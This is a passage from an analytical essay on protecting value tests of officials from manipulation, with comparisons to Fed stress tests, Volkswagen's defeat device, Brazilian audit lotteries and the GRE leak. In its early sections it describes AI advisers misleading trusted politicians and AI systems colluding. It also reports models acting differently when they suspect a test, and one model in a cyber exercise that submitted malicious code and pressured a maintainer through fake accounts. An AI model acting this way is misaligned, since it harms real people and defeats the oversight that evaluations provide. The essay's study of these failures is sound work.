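A transcript is therefore weak evidence of whether an official's values have changed, however harmless or alarming it looks. Anna Gausen, a researcher at AISI, argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) that researchers have to measure influence in people, because it depends on the person, the setting and the length of exposure as well as on the text. This supports testing officials directly. The conversations are still worth keeping, because they may help an examiner tell tampering from an honest change of mind.

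### Trusted AI advisers

Experiments that use short chats between strangers may miss the most likely way for an AI system to influence an official. Some writers on AI risk expect such influence to come from trust built over months and from control of information. For example, a politician might ignore an AI system's warning about a bridge and later have to pay for expensive repairs. If the system then reported that a longtime adviser was disloyal, the politician would be inclined to believe it. The same system might also summarise the politician's documents, help write the staff's memos and choose which counterarguments to show. Politicians who check everything may also fall behind rivals who don't.

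On this view no single message has to be especially persuasive. The system couldn't convince people of absurdities, but it could get them to act on false claims somewhat beyond what they would normally accept. A competing AI system might expose the lie, unless it was colluding with the first or the politician had stopped listening to it.

One objection is that this is excessive deference to a competent adviser rather than persuasion. Human experts also exaggerate the threats in their own fields, and democracies have survived this. The usual reply is that politicians still do most of the thinking about whether to trust a human expert, whereas an AI adviser could do much of that thinking for many politicians at once.

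The objection seems right about the label, and the distinction matters for a value test because an official who defers to an AI system may keep all their old values and still make terrible decisions based on false beliefs. That official would pass a value test, whether its items were secret or public. The examiner would need to check for deference separately, perhaps by comparing the official's decisions on similar cases with and without the AI system's advice.

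A trusted AI assistant could also undermine the test's secrecy. If it manages the official's diary and email, it may learn the date of the next sitting, and the official may well discuss the questions with it afterwards. An examiner who relies on secret items would have to keep AI assistants out of the room and assume that they will learn about every item the official has seen.

### AI models that recognise their own tests

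AI developers have a related problem, because their models can often tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' internal activity. How often models mention a test depends on the task. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots in hazardous situations. Where their reasoning was visible, they mentioned that they might be in a test in 19 percent of episodes that required a single reply and 6 percent of those that required step-by-step action. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models mentioned tests extremely rarely on its tasks, but warns that they may recognise a test without mentioning it.

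Models often, but not always, behave better when they suspect a test. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. But in one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

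Suspecting a test can also give a model an excuse to behave badly. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

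In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

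An examiner who hides invented requests among an official's real ones could face the same difficulty. An official who approved a dangerous request might claim to have known it was a test, and the examiner would find that hard to disprove.

In other respects, these models are only roughly comparable to a manipulator preparing a human. A model that recognises a test has to change only its own next action, much like an examinee who conceals their values. A manipulator preparing an examinee who will answer sincerely has to predict the items, change that person's answers in advance and hope that the changes last until the test. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity and replay a scenario many times, which no examiner can do with an official.

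## Field evidence from bank stress tests and car emissions tests

Most volunteers in the experiments on faking and persuasion had little to lose. Banks and car makers can have billions of dollars at stake in an official test and can pay experts to study it for years, so their behaviour is a better guide to what a determined manipulator would do. The US Federal Reserve kept the full models behind its bank stress tests secret for more than a decade before publishing them, whereas car makers knew what the emissions test involved at each second.

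### What the Federal Reserve's models compute

The Federal Reserve's stress test has four steps, which Tarullo (2016), then a Federal Reserve governor, explained in his speech *Next Steps in the Evolution of Stress Testing*. Each bank sends in detailed data on its loans, investments, income and expenses. The Federal Reserve invents a recession, specifying details such as how far unemployment rises. It runs the banks' data through its own models to project each bank's losses, revenues and capital over nine quarters. Then it publishes the results.

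Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before a bank fails. Since 2020, the stress test has helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the formula. If the models project that a bank's capital would fall from 13 percent of its risk-weighted assets to 8 percent, the bank needs a buffer of 5 percent on top of the ordinary minimum, plus enough for a year of planned dividends. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets that reduced the projected fall by one percentage point would need $10 billion less capital, whether it had become safer or had only learned how the models work.

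### Why the models were secret

The Federal Reserve published its scenarios, its results and general descriptions of its models, but withheld the full equations and computer code. This reversed the split suggested earlier for value tests, because the questions were public and the scoring rule was secret. Publishing the scenarios could work because the test used banks' loans and investments mostly as they stood on December 31. The Federal Reserve announced the scenarios early in the new year, too late for banks to adjust those holdings in response.

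An examiner of officials could use the same order. The examiner could wait until an official has made six months of real decisions, then choose which subjects to review, instead of setting new questions. A manipulator who learned the subjects at that point would be too late to change the decisions.

Tarullo gave two reasons for keeping the code secret. Banks could use it to find risks that the models underestimate and take more of them, which would improve their test results without making the banks safer. Banks might also stop developing their own models and copy the official one, creating what he called a "model monoculture" in which they would all miss the same risks.

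In *Departing Thoughts* (2017), his last speech as a Federal Reserve governor, Daniel Tarullo said that a bank with the stress test model could move into favourably treated assets for the day of the test and move back within days or weeks. His main historical example was the stress test that Congress created in 1992 for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which finance US home loans. The government published every detail of that model and opened any change to public comment. Even a housing slump as bad as that of 2006 to 2008 produced only mild losses in the model. The actual losses forced the government to take control of both companies in September 2008.

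The example supports secrecy less clearly than Tarullo suggested, because the companies may have exploited a model they knew, or the model may have been bad and slow to change. A secret model that nobody updated would have failed too. For value tests, the safer lesson is that an examiner should be free to replace test items without a public consultation each time, even if the general method is open to comment.

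### The lawsuit and the decision to publish

Banks complained that they couldn't plan without knowing how the stress-test models worked. For example, a bank that doesn't know how the models treat a certain kind of home loan can't tell how much capital each new loan will require. Tarullo answered that years of published results had given banks a reasonable idea of how the models worked. He also favoured publishing the projected losses on hypothetical sets of loans, which would help banks plan without showing them exactly where the models were weakest.

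An examiner could similarly publish the answers of invented officials and the verdict on each. But an AI system might work out the scoring rule from enough examples, so the examiner would have to publish only a few.

In December 2024, banking trade groups sued the Federal Reserve to make it open its stress test scenarios and models to public comment before using them. The Federal Reserve had expected the lawsuit and announced the same month that it would open both to comment. Its board formally proposed this in October 2025. The staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, lists what the documents would contain, including each model's equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations. The board would also publish the scenarios for comment every year, along with any large change to the models.

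Because the scenarios would now come out in October, the proposal moved the date of the balance sheets back from December 31 to September 30. The balance sheet date would therefore still come before the scenarios' release, which protects the test from last-minute preparation.

Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, based her argument mainly on fairness. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Bowman, 2025), she criticised the old test for limited transparency, large swings in results from year to year and the lack of any meaningful way to appeal. She also expected public comments to make the models more reliable. Waller (2025), in a statement of the same title, agreed that openness would build confidence in the test's fairness and help the board improve its models.

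Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, voted against the proposal. He made ten objections in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He shared Tarullo's worry about gaming, and expected the models to become outdated because each important change would need a long public review. He also pointed out that the proposal included an acknowledgment that gaming would increase, but no attempt to estimate by how much.

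Barr's objection about public comments applies especially well to value tests. Banks have an incentive to complain about parts of a model that overstate their losses, but not about parts that understate them. If regulators respond to the comments they receive, the test will get easier each year. Officials would likewise complain about value test items that had wrongly flagged them, while a manipulator who found an item that missed tampering would keep quiet. An examiner who published a value test would need to pay people to look for items that miss tampering.

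Publication is also hard to reverse. Barr noted that if public comments showed disclosure to be a mistake, the board could not make the models secret again until it had changed them substantially. An examiner who is unsure whether to publish a test has a reason to begin with limited disclosure, because a secret test can still be published later.

The dispute continued through 2026. In February, the board decided to leave each bank's capital buffer unchanged that year while it revised the models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that the decision left the buffers outdated and that recent changes had made the test too mild. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks lost less capital in the June test than in any year since 2020.

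That result is poor evidence of gaming. Barr had already complained that the 2026 scenario was mild by past standards. He had also calculated that new versions of three of the models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in 2024 or 2025, although the board expected changes to a fourth model to offset most of this. Banks could therefore have done better in June without changing anything.

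On September 30, 2026, the board adopted the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr voting against. It will take comments on the scenarios and on important model changes every year, and will average each bank's results over two years. A Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*) adds that the averaging starts in 2028, so that it uses only models the public has been able to comment on. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Clear evidence on how banks respond to the published models will probably take several years.

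### Evidence that banks game tests

*Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes how some banks gamed the tests in the late 2010s. They bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and for some banks they reduced projected losses by billions of dollars. But they offered little protection, because renewing them would have become extremely expensive once a recession began. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

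Keeping a test's scoring rule secret doesn't help much if the questions are predictable. The Federal Reserve still kept its models secret at the time, but banks could guess that the next scenario would again be a deep recession.

The best statistical evidence comes from *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018), a study of the European Union's bank stress tests of 2014 and 2016. In these tests, regulators write the scenarios, but each bank projects its losses with its own models, and supervisors check the results. Niepmann and Stebunovs used the published projections to estimate how each bank's models turned changes in growth, unemployment and inflation into losses on loans. This let them calculate what a bank would have reported in 2016 if it had kept its 2014 models.

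The banks that stood to lose most from the new scenario had changed their models in ways that reduced their losses most. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for changes in the riskiness of the banks' loans, and the reductions were greater for larger loan portfolios, where they helped most. *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018), a summary of the research, estimates that total loan losses would have been about 28 percent higher without the model changes. For the ten banks that gained most, the difference averaged 15 percent of their capital.

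Investors seem to have understood what had happened. The shares of banks with more favourable model changes rose more when the results came out, but so did the cost of insuring against those banks' failure. That cost should have fallen if investors had believed the banks had become safer.

This is strong evidence that banks will use whatever freedom a test gives them, but it doesn't show what they do with a published official model, because European banks did most of the scoring themselves and didn't have to work out how an examiner would score them. The evidence is better suited to arguing against letting an official's own department, or the AI system that advises it, run a value test. Niepmann and Stebunovs thought the US approach, with one official model for every bank, probably left much less room for manipulation.

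Secret models can also become predictable. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite research by Glasserman and Tangirala, which found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 US tests were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took both. A bank could learn much about its next result from its last one, without seeing any code. Other research they cite found that banks' own projections still differed from the Federal Reserve's in ways that were only partly predictable. Secrecy probably made precise gaming harder, but banks could still infer the broad outlines of the models from the results.

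The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, supports publication and calls fears of gaming misplaced or significantly overstated. According to a statement from the House Financial Services Committee, if banks could improve their results without reducing their risks, the models would be at fault, not their publication. This is essentially Kerckhoffs's principle, and it is a good reason to fix known weaknesses. But it assumes that regulators can build a model with few weaknesses left to find. Tarullo thought even the best models have blind spots, and the same is surely true of any test of values.

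### The price of keeping the models secret

Hiding the models also made it hard to tell whether the Federal Reserve was using them well. Tarullo acknowledged that outsiders had little chance to assess the models, and described an internal group of experts who reviewed them but took no part in designing them. This group resembles the trusted reviewers suggested earlier for a value test. But the Federal Reserve's inspector general criticised how it checked its models, according to American Banker's *How the Fed might change stress tests*. The Federal Reserve assigned staff to the work as each year's test approached instead of employing people full time, and so fell short of what it demanded of banks.

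A hidden rule also leaves room for bias. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2015 study by Bird and colleagues, which found that the Federal Reserve appeared to publish overly favourable results for large banks and overly harsh ones for banks with little capital. An examiner of officials might similarly be tempted to spare powerful people and make an example of others. Banks could at least compare the official loss estimates with their own, whereas an official who failed a secret value test would have nothing comparable to check the result against.

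Instead of publishing the models, Barr proposed to stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. Ordinary published rules would set them at a level high enough to make up the difference, and supervisors would use the test to look for weaknesses. He argued that this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models. According to Banking Dive, the Bank Policy Institute replied that the change would be poor policy and inconsistent with the law. Barr accepted that the requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely.

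His idea has a smaller drawback for value tests, because the test is too inaccurate to justify a penalty anyway. Examiners can defend secret items more easily if they use a flag only to open an inquiry, and let published rules govern what happens to the official afterwards, than if they remove people for failing.

### How Volkswagen recognised the test

In 2016, Tarullo contrasted stress tests with pollution limits, where a company that meets the required figure has achieved the rule's purpose. By 2017 he was citing Volkswagen as a case where meeting the figure had not achieved that purpose.

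Regulators used to approve cars mainly in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds, which in Europe took about 20 minutes. Volkswagen installed software that recognised this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

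In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University who were not looking for fraud attached portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. In September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve its next diesels without an explanation, the company admitted it had used software to cheat on the tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

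The researchers only had to measure the same emissions somewhere else and notice that the two results disagreed. They didn't need a secret test or any knowledge of the software. The BMW's results mattered too, because they showed that a diesel car could stay within the limit on those roads.

### Testing cars on the road

Volkswagen's fraud was extreme, but other cars also polluted much less in the laboratory than on the road. The European limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Road measurements compiled by the International Council on Clean Transportation in 2014 averaged about seven times that limit. Some engines, for example, reduced their emission controls in weather colder than the laboratory, so they emitted more on the road than in the test.

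The European Union had begun preparing road tests before the scandal and introduced them for new models in September 2017. Portable equipment on board now measures whether a car stays within the emissions limit during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, open country and motorways. Traffic, weather and hills vary from one drive to the next. Regulators at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams, and later tightened this. They also replaced the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one. In later measurements, diesels approved under the new rules emitted much less nitrogen oxide on the road than their predecessors.

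The rules of the road test are public, including the range of temperatures and driving styles that count. Manufacturers still can't prepare for one exact drive, and a car that stays clean across the whole range is clean in most of the conditions that matter. But they can design cars to stay clean only within that range, so a car may pollute more in colder weather or under harder acceleration than the rules cover. The road test replaced a public test that covered fewer conditions, and it worked better without being secret.

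This evidence supports the earlier suggestion that a very broad value test might still work after publication, at least for sincere examinees. It offers less hope against examinees that conceal their values, because they could pass by recalling how an examinee with unmanipulated values would answer, while a car has no similar way to meet an emissions limit on the road.

### Testing values without a tailpipe

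Regulators can measure a car's exhaust emissions at any time. Bank supervisors have to wait for a recession to learn whether their projections were right, although they can check in the meantime how well the models predict ordinary losses. Nobody can measure an official's values directly. Secrecy therefore matters least for cars, where a second measurement can expose a car that was prepared for the test, and more for values, where an examiner may have little evidence besides the test.

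An official's real decisions are the closest equivalent to a car's emissions on the road. Suppose a manipulator has fully prepared an official for the hypothetical 20-item test, leaving only a 4 percent chance that it flags them, but the official still makes telltale choices in 30 percent of real cases. If an examiner could judge 20 real cases as accurately as 20 test items, reviewing them would restore the catch rate to 76 percent. The mismatch between good test answers and strange decisions would also be informative in itself, as the mismatch between laboratory and road results was for the Volkswagens.

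Real cases are much harder to judge, however. The researchers who tested cars on the road had a legal limit and a working instrument, whereas an examiner would have to estimate how an official would have decided a new case before any manipulation. New facts, orders from a superior or political pressure could also explain an unusual choice. If these influences raised the rate of suspicious-looking choices among officials who had not been manipulated from 10 to 15 percent, the false alarm rate would rise from about 4 percent to 17 percent.

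Volkswagen's cars polluted on every ordinary drive, so anyone who measured their emissions on the road would probably have found the problem. But a concealing official could decide hundreds of routine cases normally and act on the new values only once, when asked to approve something irreversible. Sincere examinees have no reason to wait, so reviewing their everyday work is more likely to reveal the change. For the few irreversible decisions, a second person's approval may be a better safeguard than any test of the first.

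## Field evidence on random selection and changing questions

Road tests of cars are hard to prepare for partly because no two drives are the same. An examiner of officials could likewise vary the questions, the date or the people tested. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists four ways to stop people gaming a measure: randomization, secrecy, diversification (using several different measures) and post hoc specification (choosing the criteria after people have acted).

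Each of these methods has a drawback. People can eventually infer a secret measure from who gets rewarded, so Manheim thinks secret measures work best if the examiner uses them once and then changes them, as schools do with exams. Randomization can seem unfair, and random weights fit the real goal less well than carefully chosen ones. Diversification gives the examiner more measures to protect, and it achieves little if the same trick works on all of them. Post hoc specification lets whoever picks the criteria reach a verdict first and then look for criteria that support it.

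Combining the methods removes some of these problems. Manheim suggests fixing the parts of a measure in advance and deciding only afterwards which parts to drop or how to weight them, or letting an uninvolved third party decide. The examiner could also make that choice by a random draw, if the rules of the draw are announced beforehand. For the review of past decisions suggested earlier, the examiner could draw the subjects by lot from a published list, so that nobody could pick them to settle a grudge.

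### How much rehearsal a random draw can absorb

In the comparison with ciphers, the items drawn for each sitting are the key, but the draw stops working once a manipulator has learned enough of the item bank. A simplified version of the 20-item test gives a rough idea of how much is enough. Suppose the examiner uses items on which untampered officials almost never give a telltale answer, so one such answer raises an alarm. A tampered official gives a telltale answer on 30 percent of the items they haven't rehearsed and on none of those they have. Each draw is independent.

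If the official has rehearsed half of the bank, each item has a 15 percent chance of producing a telltale answer. The chance of at least one in 20 is

1 − 0.85^20 ≈ 96%

so rehearsing half the bank achieves almost nothing. Even an official who has rehearsed 90 percent of it gets caught about 46 percent of the time, because a typical draw still includes two items they have never seen.

But this assumes that practice on some items doesn't help with the others. Suppose rehearsing half the bank also cuts the rate of telltale answers on the unseen half from 30 percent to 5 percent. The test then catches only about 40 percent of tampered officials, fewer than if they had rehearsed 90 percent of the bank and the practice hadn't helped with the rest.

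The test is also harsh on honest people. If untampered officials slip on just 1 percent of items, about 18 percent of them will give at least one telltale answer in 20. The examiner could wait for a second one before raising an alarm:

| Examinee | Flagged after one telltale answer | Flagged after two |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered, no rehearsal | 99.9% | 99% |
| Tampered, half the bank rehearsed | 96% | 82% |
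| Tampered, 90% of the bank rehearsed | 46% | 12% |
| Tampered, half rehearsed, and practice helps with the rest | 40% | 9% |
| Untampered | 18% | 2% |

Requiring a second telltale answer before flagging manipulation removes most of the false alarms, and it misses fairly few additional cases while half of the question bank is still unfamiliar. It makes the test much weaker against heavy rehearsal, or against practice that carries over to unfamiliar questions.

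The noisier test used in earlier sections tolerates less leakage. Untampered officials give telltale answers on 10 percent of its items, so it needs a threshold of five. If rehearsal lowers a tampered official's rate to the same 10 percent on half of the item bank, the catch rate falls from 76 percent to 37 percent. If 90 percent of the bank is rehearsed, it falls to about 8 percent. Random draws can therefore compensate for leaks only if untampered officials almost never fail the items, and nobody knows whether such items exist for values.

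Random draws help only while the unseen items stay hard. Many of those items were never hard for concealing examinees, who remember their old views, so even the row where practice carries over may make the test look better than it is. Real answers would also cluster more than the arithmetic allows for. An official who slips on one dilemma about shutting down an AI system, or gets through it, will probably do the same on the others, so a tampered official is less likely to give at least one telltale answer in the 20.

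### Lotteries for audits in Brazil

Governments have tried random selection to check officials for corruption rather than manipulated values. In 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery. It held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited journalists and political parties to watch. Auditors then visited the chosen towns and examined how the mayor's administration had spent federal money over the previous few years.

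The arrangement closely follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Everyone knows how the draw works and roughly what the auditors look for, but nobody knows the result of the next draw. By the time a mayor learns of the audit, most of the money has already been spent. The public draw also makes it hard for the agency to single out the government's opponents.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced a municipality's later corruption by 8 percent and raised the chance of later legal action by 20 percent. They attribute the fall in corruption mostly to fear of legal consequences. This is good evidence that audits have an effect, but it provides little evidence about the lottery itself, because the study compares towns that had already been audited with towns that had not, and all of them faced the same kind of draw.

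A later experiment in Brazil addressed the question more directly. The audit agency told a randomly chosen group of municipalities that their chance of an audit in the coming year was about 20 percentage points higher than usual. Zamboni and Litschig (2018) report in *Audit risk and rent extraction* that irregularities in local purchasing fell, but they found no evidence of a change in the quality of basic health services. Mayors in this group still didn't know whether auditors would come, but neither did mayors elsewhere, so the experiment tested the effect of making audits more likely rather than less predictable.

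### What the Indonesian road experiment tested

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Benjamin Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4 percent of such projects. Olken had officials in some villages told before construction began that an audit was certain, so from their point of view the audits were not random. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the roads should have cost. Where the audit was certain, the share of spending that the engineers couldn't account for fell by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28 percent.

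So a fully announced check worked, probably because an official who expects an auditor has few ways to prepare except by stealing less. The auditor can see whether the sand and gravel are in the road. A value test doesn't give the same assurance, because an official who knows it is coming can prepare their answers and keep their new values.

Some of the corruption also shifted to hiring. In villages that were certain to be audited, project officials' relatives were more likely to get jobs on the road project, which is harder for an auditor to object to than missing gravel. This resembles the earlier worry that a manipulator would change only the views that a test is known to leave out.

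None of these studies isolates the effect of unpredictability. That would require two groups with the same number of audits, one told the dates in advance and the other told only the odds. Simple arithmetic suggests that either approach could deter more stealing. Suppose an official gains 1 from stealing in a given year and loses 10 if caught. With a random 25 percent chance of an audit, the average loss is 2.5, so stealing isn't worthwhile in any year. If the auditors instead announce that they will audit every fourth year's accounts, stealing is worthwhile in the other three. But if an official loses only 3 when caught, the average loss under random audits is 0.75, which deters nobody, while the announced audits still prevent stealing in one year out of four.

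Sincere examinees have nothing to be deterred from, but random timing still helps to catch them because prepared answers fade, as the persuasion experiments suggested. Choosing examinees at random does not by itself help to catch them. If the examiner tests a random quarter of officials each round, the 20-item test finds about 19 percent of the tampered ones per round, compared with 76 percent when everyone is tested. Testing fewer officials saves money, which may be reason enough to do it, but testing everyone on an unannounced date would find more.

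### How Kaplan's staff collected the GRE

Exam companies have the longest experience of protecting banks of test questions from people who want to learn them. In November 1993, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive, computerised version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which US graduate schools use for admissions. The computer chose each question based on the candidate's previous answers, so in theory no two people would get the same test. Candidates could take it on almost any day, whereas the paper version ran a few times a year with new questions each time.

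In the second half of 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 of its employees to take the computerised test. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland described what happened in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (1997). ETS had used a single pool of questions for almost a year and replaced it with a second in October. Three employees who took the test in the following weeks remembered many of the same questions. Kaplan sent 15 more employees in different parts of the country and compiled their reports into a list of about 200 questions then in use.

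The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported that Kaplan's list contained 70 to 80 percent of the questions on the test. Kaplan said it had told its employees only to remember what they could, because it wanted to see what a few people could put together by talking to their friends. It gave the list to ETS, which suspended the test for a week. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, said there was no evidence that anyone's results had been compromised. Kaplan had shown that the questions were easy to collect, but not how much a candidate would gain from having them.

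A random draw from a value test's item bank would wear out at a similar speed if the bank were small. When each sitting uses 20 items from a bank of N, the share of the bank that nobody has seen after k sittings is about

(1 − 20/N)^k

If every examinee remembers every item, 22 sittings expose 90 percent of a 200-item bank. A 2,000-item bank takes about 230 sittings, which 100 officials with separate draws would reach in their third round. Giving everyone the same items at the same time slows this exposure, but the GRE couldn't do this because ETS let candidates take the test on almost any day.

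*ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardised exams, quotes court papers in which two ETS test developers worried, a year before the launch, that groups of examinees would memorise parts of the question pool and combine them. Another ETS designer wrote that no limit on how often questions appear could rule this out. In May 1994, ETS nevertheless assured a New York State Senate committee that it was using many pools at once, when it was using only one. The senators could not check this because the pools were secret, which is a drawback of secrecy unrelated to cheating. The error came out only because a company with its own commercial motives investigated.

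Afterwards, a critic quoted in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) claimed that someone who took the test twice in six months would know half of the questions. ETS replied that there had been "no chance" of cheating by memorising earlier ones. But in later testimony quoted by FairTest, Cole accepted that one or two good memorisers could have given the next candidate a substantial advantage.

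ETS sued Kaplan for copying its questions. The judge wrote that if Kaplan had simply told ETS about the problem, no reasonable person would have thought it had done wrong. But Kaplan had also hired a public relations firm, written to the deans of some 80 universities and advertised its discovery, so he left it for trial whether its use of the questions was fair. The case was settled before trial. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again. An examiner who wants outsiders to attack a value test should agree with them beforehand on what they may collect and publish. Otherwise the people most able to find a leak have reason not to look for one.

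### Limiting how often each item appears

After the suspension, ETS offered the GRE on fewer days, rotated several pools of questions and sped up the writing of new ones. It also relied on exposure limits, rules that stop the computer from using the same questions too often. ETS had already published a report on these limits, *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* (1993), in the year it launched the test.

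Adaptive tests need such limits because the computer always wants the item that will tell it most about the person in front of it, and a few items are better at this than all the rest. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe some 30 methods. One of the simplest picks the first item at random from the five best, the second from the four best, and so on, until the fifth item, after which the computer always uses the best one available. The best-known method, which Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, works like this:

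1. The examiner sets a ceiling. For example, no item may appear in more than 20 percent of tests.
2. A computer simulates a large number of tests and counts how often it would pick each item as the best next choice.
3. Each item gets a number, k, which is the chance that the examinee will actually see it once the computer has picked it. An item that the computer picks in 50 percent of tests gets a k of 0.4, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. An item that it picks in only 10 percent of tests gets a k of 1.
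4. Holding back the popular items makes the computer pick others more often, so the examiner runs the simulation again and adjusts the numbers until no item exceeds the ceiling.
5. In the live test, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 each time it picks an item. If the number is no greater than k, the examinee sees the item. If it is greater, the computer drops that item for this examinee and tries the next best.

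A ceiling also sets a minimum size for the bank. If every test has 20 items and no item may appear in more than 20 percent of tests, the bank needs at least 100 items. A ceiling of 1 percent requires 2,000.

The method can still overexpose an item within one group of examinees. In Kelly's *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* (1999), a very difficult item appears in 20 percent of simulated tests overall but in nearly all of those taken by the most able candidates, who could easily warn one another. A value test that adapted to each official's job would have the same problem, since an item about copying an AI system might be rare overall but appear in nearly every test given to the few people who can authorise copying. The usual remedy is to set a separate limit for each group of similar examinees, and Kelly reports that ETS was doing this for the GRE by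 1999.

Exposure limits work much better against casual leaks than against organised ones. With a 20 percent ceiling and every item used equally often, a colleague who has just taken the test can pass on about a fifth of the next person's items. Ten colleagues who pool their memories can pass on about 89 percent. An AI system that advises all ten in effect pools their memories. According to FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability*, test makers said after the Kaplan affair that they had begun using much larger question pools and changing them more often, but there was no proof of it. Reused questions later leaked from the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, in a case involving the website Scoretop.com.

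Exam companies can also look for leaked items in the results, because a question suddenly becomes easier when many candidates have seen it in advance. This would hardly work for a value test, because only the tampered officials gain from a leak, while nearly every candidate gains from a leaked exam. If one official in a hundred has been tampered with and all of them fully rehearse an item, its overall rate of telltale answers would fall only from 10.2 percent to 10.0 percent, which is too small a change to notice.

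In 1994 John Katzman, who founded a competitor of Kaplan, proposed that test makers reuse all their old, published questions. He argued that if the computer chose from 10,000 of them, students couldn't memorise enough answers to matter, even though the questions were public. His proposal is in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet.

Preparing a sincere examinee for a published bank of 2,000 value items would take about 15 months at an hour a day, by the earlier estimate. At the same rate, preparing one for 10,000 items would take about six years. The larger bank would still do little against examinees who conceal their values.

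### A published test that a president takes

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) is a short screening test for early signs of dementia. People taking it copy a cube, draw a clock, name animals, remember five words and repeatedly subtract seven, and they can score up to 30 points. Fortune (2026) reports that Donald Trump's physicians gave his score as 30 at checkups in 2018 and 2025, and the Miami Herald (2026) reports another 30 in May 2026. We can't tell from a perfect score whether familiarity with the test helped, because someone who would have scored 30 without practice gets the same result.

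Trump's 2018 result made the memory test famous. Science News' *Publicity over a memory test Trump took could skew its results* describes a study of 190 news articles about the test. Some or all of the questions and answers appeared in 53.7 percent of the articles, and 17 percent encouraged readers to test themselves. The researchers warned that readers who tested themselves might score higher the next time they took the real test, and that doctors might then miss early dementia. The study didn't track how many readers took the test, so this harm is plausible but unconfirmed.

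Ziad Nasreddine, who created the MoCA, objected that it was never meant for general use, as KFF Health News' *Trump's Perfect Score On Brain Test Spawns DIY Cognitive Exam* reports. The test's owners later required training for people who give it and planned to restrict access from September 2020, according to KFF Health News' *Creator Of Brain Exam That Trump Aced Demands New Training For Testers*. These steps may limit new copies, but they can't withdraw the ones already printed in newspapers.

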